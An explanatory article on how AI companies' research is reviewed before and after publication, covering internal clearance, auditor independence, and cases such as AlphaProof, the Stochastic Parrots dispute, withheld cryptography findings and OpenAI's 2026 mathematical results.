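# Human review of AI companies' research before publication

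## What it means to review company research before publication

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems also publish research. Some of it resembles university science, such as a paper on a new training method or the proof of a theorem. Some of it, including safety studies and risk reports, concerns the companies' own products. A risk report sets out a company's argument and evidence about the dangers of one of its models. Companies post much of this work on their own websites before anyone outside has checked it. Review means checking a result so that other people can decide how far to rely on it. Employees, hired experts, strangers or, in some cases, software can do this before or after publication.

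### From draft to journal

Suppose a company's AI system finds a new proof. The researchers write a draft and circulate it within their team. Managers, lawyers or a committee then decide whether the company's staff may publish the work, a step called internal clearance. They may care about trade secrets or legal exposure as much as about whether the proof is right. Only they can block publication in every outlet, and if they do, the public will probably never learn that the result existed.

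The company may also choose to send the draft to outside readers, perhaps two or three professors who know the problem, who can usually only advise. Clearance and outside reading are both forms of pre-release review, which means any checking before a result becomes public, whoever does it.

Publication often starts with a blog post. The company may hold a press call beforehand so that journalists can have stories ready for the same day. A preprint, meaning a paper released before peer review, may accompany the post, follow weeks later or never appear. Preprint servers accept nearly any paper that fits their subject, so being posted on one is little evidence that a paper is right.

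Peer review usually comes last. A journal or conference picks experts, known as referees, to assess the paper, and then accepts or rejects it. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), describes how this should work in medicine, and journals in other fields follow broadly similar customs. Under the ICMJE rules, the editor need not follow the referees' advice and can reject an article at any time before publication, even after accepting it. But the rejection applies only to that journal, so if the company has already announced the result on its blog, the post stays up. The same rules make decisions about manuscripts confidential, so the editor is not allowed to tell outsiders about the rejection.

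In post-publication review, any reader can check a result once it is public, and the authors can correct or withdraw it if a reader finds a fault. This can be enough on its own. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, as a series of preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never published it in a journal. Mathematicians checked it anyway, and Perelman turned down both a Fields Medal and a million-dollar prize for it. ICMJE acknowledges that some people think real peer review begins only when a paper is published. When a company announces a result before submitting it to a journal, the journal's referees start work only after the news coverage.

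Two more terms do not belong to any one stage. In formal verification, software such as Lean checks a proof line by line after someone has written it in the software's language. In independent review, the work is checked by people whom the company does not employ or control and who are free to state their findings publicly. Independent review can happen before or after release.

### What there is to check

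Correctness is one of six things a reviewer can look into, although most people who hear that experts have reviewed a paper take it to mean that the paper is correct. For a proof, the evidence is the argument, and the right reviewer is a specialist in that branch of mathematics or a proof-checking program. For an experiment, the evidence is the data and the code. According to ICMJE, some medical editors ask an independent biostatistician to analyse the data from a trial before they accept the paper, which a referee with only the manuscript could not do.

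A company can announce a correct result in a misleading way. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the announcement with the result and know how ordinary readers will understand it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of auditing in AI and other industries, describes how the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a civil liberties group's test method. Whether or not the figure was correct, it had no bearing on the main complaint, which was about where the company got its pictures of people's faces.

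Checking whether a paper credits earlier work takes a reviewer who has followed the neighbouring literature for years. If the work is AI-generated, the reviewer may also need the prompts and logs, which the company holds, because language models can reproduce people's ideas without attribution. That risk is one of the worries behind the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines from mathematicians, computer scientists and historians described in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Another is that a company may choose questions that show off its model, while mathematicians tend to choose questions for the new techniques an answer might bring. Reviewers can't tell from a proof alone whether the theorem was worth proving. Judging that takes people with a view of the whole field, and they will often disagree.

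The evidence of a conflict of interest is usually in contracts and shareholdings, which a reviewer who is a number theorist, for example, has no special skill in reading. The reviewer may have a conflict too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI, points out that many experts on that AI hold shares in those companies.

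The sixth matter is whether publishing the work would help someone do harm. This review must happen before publication, because dangerous information can't be withdrawn once it is out. The reviewer needs expertise in a field such as biology or computer security, and needs to see details that the company might leave out of the published version. In biosecurity, Brundage and colleagues note, even the questions and answer keys used to test a model may contain information that should not circulate widely. So a reviewer concerned with danger may ask for cuts that leave the next reviewer unable to check whether the work is correct.

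No one person is likely to be good at all six. When a company announces that outside experts have reviewed its work, it is useful to ask which of the six they reviewed and what material they had.

### Who counts as independent

Writers on auditing use the same terms for different arrangements. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor "external" if the audited organization hires it and "third-party" if the organization does not, as with regulators and journalists. Raji and colleagues, however, count the human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar as a third-party audit, even though Facebook itself engaged the non-profit that carried it out. They acknowledge that the terminology is unsettled and advise looking at the actual arrangements rather than the label. Most of what matters is who chooses the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer may see, and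 whether the reviewer may publish.

| | Employee | Paid consultant | Journal referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The company | The company | The journal's editor |
| Who pays? | The company, through a salary | The company, through a fee | Usually nobody |
| What may the reviewer see? | Potentially everything, if managers agree | Whatever the contract allows | The manuscript and the supporting material that reaches the journal |
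| May the reviewer publish? | Only with internal clearance | Only as the contract allows | Not while the manuscript is confidential |

An employee reviewing a company's research can ask the person who ran an experiment about the attempts that failed, and no outsider has that kind of access. But the employee's findings need the same clearance as anything else the company publishes. Raji and colleagues note that Google dismissed members of its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an internal audit department, even one with some distance from the product teams, is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own.

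A consultant's independence depends heavily on the contract. A sensible contract sets the same fee whatever the findings. Brundage and colleagues think this is not enough, because a consultant may still suspect that the next job, or continued access, depends on a favourable report. Other professions try to limit the problem by capping how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, typically at 10% or 15% of annual fees. AI has so few leading companies that auditors could find such a cap hard to meet. A client's control over publication can also compromise a hired reviewer's work, and Raji and colleagues cite as an example the consulting company ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which sells hiring software. AI companies mostly negotiate terms with reviewers privately, one contract at a time, and some do not even disclose who tested their systems. OpenAI has made some of its terms public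 in *Strengthening safety with external testing*, which covers the confidentiality and publication rules for its outside testers.

The journal referee does best on the first two questions. The company neither picks nor pays the referee, and ICMJE expects referees to declare any relationship that might bias them and to step aside if they have a conflict. The referee does worst of the three on access. ICMJE asks editors to pass on all materials relevant to the evaluation, but an editor can pass on only what the journal has. The referee must also keep the manuscript confidential, and editors should not publish a referee's comments unless both the referee and the author agree. Peer review therefore meets only part of the definition of independent review given above. The company does not control the referee, but the public usually sees only the published paper, if there is one, and not the referee's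 report.

Good answers to all four questions do not guarantee that a reviewer will check for the right problems. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial facial recognition systems, but Raji and colleagues write that until 2019 it did not measure how results differed between demographic groups. When it did, it found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

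### AlphaProof, from announcement to journal

On July 25, 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, a system that searches for mathematical proofs written in Lean. Together with a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, it had solved four of the six problems set that month at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Google DeepMind's blog post *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gave the score as 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four problems, including one that only five contestants solved.

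There was some outside review before release. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the olympiad's problem selection committee that year, scored the solutions under the contest's own rules. Both were clearly qualified, but the post leaves some of the four questions unanswered. It does not state who chose them, whether anyone paid them, or what they could have published if the marks had been poor. Gowers did speak freely afterwards. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) quotes his social media comment that human contestants would undoubtedly have scored higher with as much time per problem.

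That comment is about the headline, and the company had given readers the information they needed to judge it. The post disclosed that people had translated the problems into Lean by hand and that the systems took up to three days on some of them, compared with nine hours in total for the students. Wieser (2024) announced the result for the team in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a thread on the Lean community's public chat. Three minutes later the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether a system that needed three days for one problem could claim a silver medal. Within two hours another member offered congratulations on an article in *The New York Times*.

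Readers could also check correctness that afternoon, because Google DeepMind had posted AlphaProof's Lean proofs. They could compare the formal statements with the original olympiad problems and work through the steps. Little more than an hour after the announcement, the mathematician Floris van Doorn, who had read only the first few lines, called the proofs "incredibly ugly". One began with a pointless induction on the number 12, then put all the substantive reasoning in the first case. Another member of the thread, Kevin Lacker, answered that the proof was weird but completely valid. Members also established that where a problem asked for a number or a set, the system had found the answer itself rather than just proving one that people supplied.

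They could not examine the method, and no one outside the company could repeat the experiment. A member asked what a single step of the search consisted of, and Wieser replied that this was probably among the technical details the company had promised to release soon. Van Doorn wondered how much computing power the company had used. Jason Rute, another member, could not tell what the system was doing for three days, or whether the name AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing algorithm, described how AlphaProof worked or was "just branding".

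Some details of AlphaProof came out piecemeal. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a blogger's close reading of the proofs, written before the 2025 olympiad, notes that there were few primary sources and relies mainly on the original post and a talk by Thomas Hubert, one of the researchers. The blogger learned from Hubert's slides that the system generated on the order of 100 candidate answers to a problem and then tried to prove or disprove each one. That detail is useful, but a talk is a thin basis for judging a method, let alone rebuilding it.

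The full account appeared in *Nature* on November 12, 2025, just under sixteen months after the announcement. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), says that AlphaProof trained on 80 million statements translated automatically into Lean. The earlier blog post had described the starting point as about one million problems in ordinary language. The release also says that the researchers acknowledge limits on other kinds of difficult problem. Jim Portegies, the mathematician who led work on the Leiden Declaration, complains that technology companies often keep key details private, and Scientific American gives AlphaProof's long wait as an example. The complaint is fair about the method, because researchers who wanted to build on the system had to wait until the following year for a proper description, though anyone could have checked the three proofs on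 the first day.

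## How AI companies decide what their researchers may publish

Researchers at AI companies need their employer's permission to publish, whereas university researchers can usually send a paper to a journal without asking anyone. A company may refuse for reasons unrelated to whether the paper is right, such as protecting its reputation, keeping an advantage over competitors, or stopping dangerous information from spreading. Companies seldom publicly explain how they decide, so much of what outsiders know comes from leaked messages and from people who quit after a dispute. These sources provide more information about refusals than about routine approvals.

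### From draft to permission

Google's procedure is the best known because managers had to defend it during a dispute in 2020. Before sending a paper to a journal or conference, the author entered the draft in an internal approval system. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company required two weeks for this review. A team from several departments read the draft and could approve it, ask for changes or rule it unsuitable for submission. Dean wrote that papers often needed changes.

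In 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review and told researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects. By 2025, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an account of *Financial Times* reporting, researchers at Google DeepMind needed multiple approvals before publishing, and certain papers faced a six-month embargo.

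Instead of refusing a paper, reviewers can ask its authors to drop the name of a product, soften a conclusion, leave out technical detail or remove the company's name. They can also delay publication, which hurts more in AI than in most fields because a competitor may publish the same idea within months. An author who disagrees can argue with managers or resign. There is normally no outside panel to appeal to, and an author who publishes without permission could be fired.

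### Protecting the company's reputation

Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters described Google's sensitive topics review in December 2020. The review covered subjects including face analysis, sentiment analysis (software that guesses people's feelings) and any sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. According to an internal page, even projects that seemed inoffensive could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Reuters found that Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three cases. One paper was about systems that recommend content, as YouTube does. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. The authors later removed all references to Google products. Google declined to comment on the story.

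The procedure became publicly known through a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote it with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They argued that such models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from the web pages they learn from, and produce fluent text that people mistake for understanding. Google already used language models in its search engine. After the authors submitted the paper to a conference, managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru set conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said, and offered to arrange a date to leave if it would not meet them. Google ended her employment at once and said it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru said she had been fired.

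Dean gave two reasons for the decision on the paper: the authors had shared it only a day before the conference deadline, and they had ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google employees who supported Gebru disputed the first reason. They analyzed the approval system and found that authors submitted just under half of all papers with a day's notice or less. On the second, Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked Le Roux's own submissions for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review.

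Dean's complaint about research missing from the paper may have been fair, and journal referees often make the same complaint. But an author gets to read a referee's complaint, and usually revises the paper or submits it elsewhere. Gebru could not find out who had objected. The conference's referees accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021. By then Google had promised to change its review procedure, and some teams were trying a questionnaire meant to identify risky projects early.

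The disagreements at OpenAI have been less about single papers. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, rebuked the board member Helen Toner for co-writing a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its competitor Anthropic. Miles Brundage, who later led the proposal for outside audits that the previous section drew on, left OpenAI in October 2024. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable in a company, but that they had become too tight. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was breaking up his team and moving its economic researchers under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji.

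WIRED published an investigation of those economists' work in December 2025. Four people told the magazine that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* gives data on the jobs that AI might replace as an example. At least two members of the team had left partly for this reason, including Tom Cunningham, who moved to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. His farewell message, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

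OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope and that its economists still published rigorous work. After Cunningham left, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. A company can hold that view without suppressing research, but the effect can be much the same if an economist with bad news about jobs has to wait until someone has a remedy to announce with it.

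The team still speaks publicly about employment. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) records an April 2026 talk by one of its labour economists, Alex Martin Richmond, on what usage data show about the labour market. The talk is some evidence against the broadest version of the charge, but it does not settle the narrower one, which concerns findings that would embarrass the company. An outsider would need to see unpublished drafts to test that version. Even the drafts might not be enough, because researchers who expect a refusal can choose another subject.

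### Keeping ahead of competitors

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and other companies built successful products on it. That history helps explain why Google DeepMind became more careful about publishing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company also embargoed papers on generative AI, which produces text and images, for six months if it considered them strategically sensitive.

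Delaying a description of a new training method protects a trade secret, but some of the other reported refusals are harder to justify that way. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers also stopped comparisons in which Gemini, Google's family of models, did worse than competitors. Such results give competitors little technical help, but customers would like to know about them. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models for fear of appearing hostile.

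DeepMind responded that it still shared a great deal of research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute. A person close to the company told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind did not block papers on security flaws and routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This contradicts the scientists' account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the papers.

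Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily under the new rules. DeepMind did publish AlphaProof's method in *Nature* seven months after the report, which partly answers her doubt. It is unclear from the dates alone how much of the long wait for that paper was due to clearance, because journal review often takes many months.

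Strict clearance can also make it harder for a company to recruit and keep researchers, who build careers on published papers. One former employee told the *Financial Times* that not being allowed to publish is "a career killer". *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks where technical staff work. In the spring of 2023, DeepMind was hiring about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the summer of 2026, it was hiring only about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including large cash offers from competitors, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. OpenAI and Anthropic also limit publication and still do better on Zeki's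 measure, so publication rules are probably not the main cause. Still, the need to recruit gives a company some reason to let researchers publish some of their work.

### Withholding dangerous findings

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in convincing prose. The company published a paper about the model but released only a version about a twelfth of the full size, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse it.

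Some scientists complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger for publicity, and that nobody could check its results without the model. Withholding the model delayed public access for only a limited time. In August, two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-sized model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI later released the original, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This could mean either that the caution worked or that it was never necessary.

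The episode influenced work by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose founders included Google, Microsoft and Facebook. In 2021 the Partnership issued voluntary advice on responsible publication. It urged research managers to consider a project's possible consequences early on and to commend researchers who identify harmful ones. It also asked conferences and journals to set up a separate review for risky papers, which would bring people from outside the company into the decision, but only after the company had agreed to submit the paper.

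A much harder case arose in July 2026, when researchers at Anthropic used one of its models to find better attacks on two cryptographic methods, and the company published both. Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, protects bank payments, passwords and nearly everything else on the internet. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. The other worked on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that neither finding affected any system in use.

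Later findings did concern methods in use, and the company treated them differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws have always been present in the underlying mathematics. According to the companies, they pose no immediate threat and do not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

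Coordinated disclosure of a software flaw normally ends with publication, once the maker has fixed the program or a deadline has passed. The joint statement sets no date for publishing the methods. One reason for caution is that no single company can fix a weakness in mathematics that thousands of organizations rely on. Each organization has to switch to a replacement, and even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish switching their own systems until the first half of 2027.

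*The New York Times* reported on December 3 that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had gone beyond advising on disclosure and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team in close touch with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The joint statement two days later did not mention a pause.

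VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied, but two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. One of them said that Anthropic had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's work had stopped in November. Anthropic still published new papers on November 30 about lattice cryptography, the basis of much post-quantum encryption. A company can pause new research and still publish finished work, and the companies describe the lattice results as unrelated to the weaknesses they are withholding.

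The Reuters story, carried in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, also describes rules the agency was considering. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Altman seemed content to let the government decide, and said on a podcast that encryption was a special case because of the state's strong interest in it.

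Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to slowing research into breaking ciphers. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that if American companies stop trying, nothing prevents other countries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose an attack on a system in use, particularly when others need time to respond. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.

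The joint statement offers some evidence for Goldwasser's view. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third group could plausibly do the same. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, similarly told Reuters that nobody can monopolize mathematical discoveries. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters story, reports that the agency's critics also worry about the many foreign experts at American AI companies, some of whom might lose access to their own results under a clearance rule.

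The case for a pause depends on how well the companies can keep their work secret. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China would steal it. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, so a pause would leave no finished attack to steal. Pausing makes sense if theft is likely and independent discovery is slow, but if other countries are only a few months behind, defenders mostly lose time. Outsiders have little evidence for judging which is true, because the companies and the government are keeping the findings secret.

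### What companies publish less of

Individual disputes cannot show whether clearance changes what companies publish overall. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out the 1,178 that dealt with safety and reliability. They divided the credit for papers with authors at several institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half a paper.

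After this adjustment, the universities had 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies had 1,527, but other researchers cited the companies' papers more often, about 120,000 times compared with 79,000. The companies' safety research mostly covered work done before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave well. Research on bias had become largely a university subject. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that appear once people use a product. Papers containing these words made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The table shows the study's counts by subject and rates calculated from its totals.

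| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Audits and disclosure standards | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
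| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The gap in publication rates appears narrower than the paper implies when it warns that companies "severely neglect" these risks. Companies published markedly less than universities on medicine and misinformation, and somewhat less on finance. On factual and coding errors they published about twice as much as the universities, relative to their size, perhaps because customers complain about errors and fixing them helps sell the product. Most of the other subjects had so few papers that a few more or fewer would change the comparison. On copyright, eleven institutions published only five papers in total, at a time when AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits.

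The counts have some technical weaknesses. A keyword search for "persuasion" misses a paper that uses only the word "manipulation". The researchers did not collect papers from Meta's website by hand, and they left out system cards, the documents that companies publish about a model's abilities and risks when they release it. One of OpenAI's most influential papers, with about 13,000 citations, appears to be missing from the data. The period covered ends just before the *Financial Times* report on DeepMind, so it also excludes the later departures of OpenAI's economists and the dispute over cryptography.

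A more basic limit is that published papers contain no information about unpublished ones. A company may have few papers on medical advice because nobody there studied it, because staff studied it only for internal use, or because managers refused permission to publish. Strauss and colleagues found that publications fell between 2023 and 2024 at many of the institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may be holding papers back on purpose, but also mention its turn from pure research towards Gemini, which would produce the same drop. A company could show whether it is holding papers back by publishing each year how many drafts its staff submitted for clearance, how many it changed, delayed or refused, and why.

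### Why clearance is not independent review

Internal clearance can improve a paper, for example when a lawyer notices that a dataset contains people's private messages. But the manager who signs off is mainly deciding whether publication suits the company, so permission to publish is weak evidence that a result is right. The reviewers work for the organization that gains or loses by the decision, and they do not publish their reasons. Gebru, who co-wrote the paper under review, could not learn the reviewers' names.

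Giving an outside body a say does not necessarily make the review independent. The companies do not employ or control the NSA, and the agency warned the public on December 2 that organizations should move to post-quantum methods. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it has its own interest in who learns of a weakness, and much of its work is secret. Readers of the joint statement still can't check what the companies found or whether they were right to withhold it.

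Checking each published paper carefully would not make up for a biased choice of which papers to publish. Suppose a company runs ten sound studies of whether its chatbot gives safe medical advice. Seven find no serious problem and three find dangerous errors. If managers clear only the seven, those papers may all be accurate and pass peer review, but doctors who read them will still think the chatbot is safer than it is. The journal's referees cannot correct this, because the company never sent them the other three.

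## How AI companies released mathematical results in 2026

After managers clear a result, the company still has to decide which outsiders, if any, should read it before publication. Mathematics is a good field for studying that decision because a specialist can check a proof without the company's data or computers. In May 2026, OpenAI had outside mathematicians check one theorem and write their own paper about it. In October, it posted 722 manuscripts at once and warned that some might be wrong.

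OpenAI already knew the risk of announcing a result without checking it. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had only found solutions people had already published. Weil deleted the post.

OpenAI's first mathematical release of 2026 carried less risk of that kind because experts could compare the results with known answers. On February 20, OpenAI published its model's attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians who had already solved the problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness in such specialized areas is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI next turned to open problems, which had no known answers.

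### The unit distance problem, May 20

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid does well, but even its count grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any fixed ε > 0, the largest possible count stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing an infinite family of arrangements that have more than *n*^(1+ε) such pairs for one fixed ε > 0.

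Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, mathematicians at OpenAI, had given the model the conjecture and asked whether Erdős was right. The model replied with hundreds of pages of reasoning and calculation, according to the newsletter Natural20. OpenAI then gave several mathematicians outside the company early access. When it announced the result, OpenAI said that an external group had checked the proof and written a companion paper explaining it.

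*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) has nine named authors, including Timothy Gowers, who had marked AlphaProof's olympiad answers two years earlier. It gives a "human-verified version" of the proof in about four pages. The rest is mostly personal comment, with a separate section by each author.

The nine experts looked for errors and also traced the proof's crucial ideas to earlier work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, by Golod and Shafarevich, and by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Much of that work belongs to algebraic number theory, so a geometer checking the proof alone could easily have missed the connection. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several of those OpenAI consulted thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been mathematically much richer than a counterexample, a view that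 a company's press office would be unlikely to volunteer.

Scientific American also notes that OpenAI solicited the companion paper, so the company chose its own reviewers. But the reviewers signed what they wrote, so readers could see what each of them thought. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Gowers calling the solution a milestone, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto writing that it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

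Will Sawin, one of the nine, then improved the result rather than correcting it, showing that ε can be a little more than 0.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America. It probably helped that the proof was short and people could follow it, though Sawin had also seen it early.

### Ten results with missing credits, August 1

On August 1 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerned how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space, and another the largest possible size of certain error-correcting codes. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean. Lean, which is software for checking proofs, accepted all ten. Quartz (2026)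 reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that Lean users type in place of a step they have not yet proved.

OpenAI said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took this to be the cost of each solution and pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

Specialists spent the next few days reading the 249-page manuscript, and many grew frustrated. They told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had announced that nobody had made progress on the main result in any of the ten problems for at least a decade.

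The Lean check could not have caught the missing credits, because the software has no information about who first thought of an idea. In May, the outside readers had supplied such credits before publication. In August, as far as is known, no outside specialist read the manuscript in advance, and the missing credits came up only in public. One well-read expert on each of the two problems might have been enough to catch them.

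### Navier–Stokes, September 8

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. On September 8, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that a smooth flow can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company spent millions of dollars on computing.

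OpenAI presented the result at a press briefing. It had checked the proof in Lean, and the paper listed "OpenAI" as its only author. There was no companion paper this time. The model used an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Córdoba was an obvious reader for the paper, but he seems not to have had an advance copy. On the day of the announcement, he told Joseph Howlett, "If it's done, that will be a big surprise for us" (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*).

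By then mathematicians were arguing about where the proof had come from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. On Monday night Buckmaster posted on social media that the two had shown blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Many in the field saw that problem as a step towards Navier–Stokes. In a statement published the same day, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress the previous week and used their method to attack the full Navier–Stokes problem.

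Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this at the briefing. He said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means, and that the pair's work had not influenced the company. "We did not use their prompt or models or proof," he said. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's own coding tool in the previous two months. According to Live Science, the company replied that his prompts could not have influenced the model.

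The two sides agree on some of the facts. Howlett reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Bubeck says the model developed it over the weekend, after the date when Buckmaster believes the news had reached OpenAI. Both facts are consistent with Buckmaster's account and with OpenAI's, because the approach came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, not Buckmaster, and a model with access to their work could have chosen it unaided.

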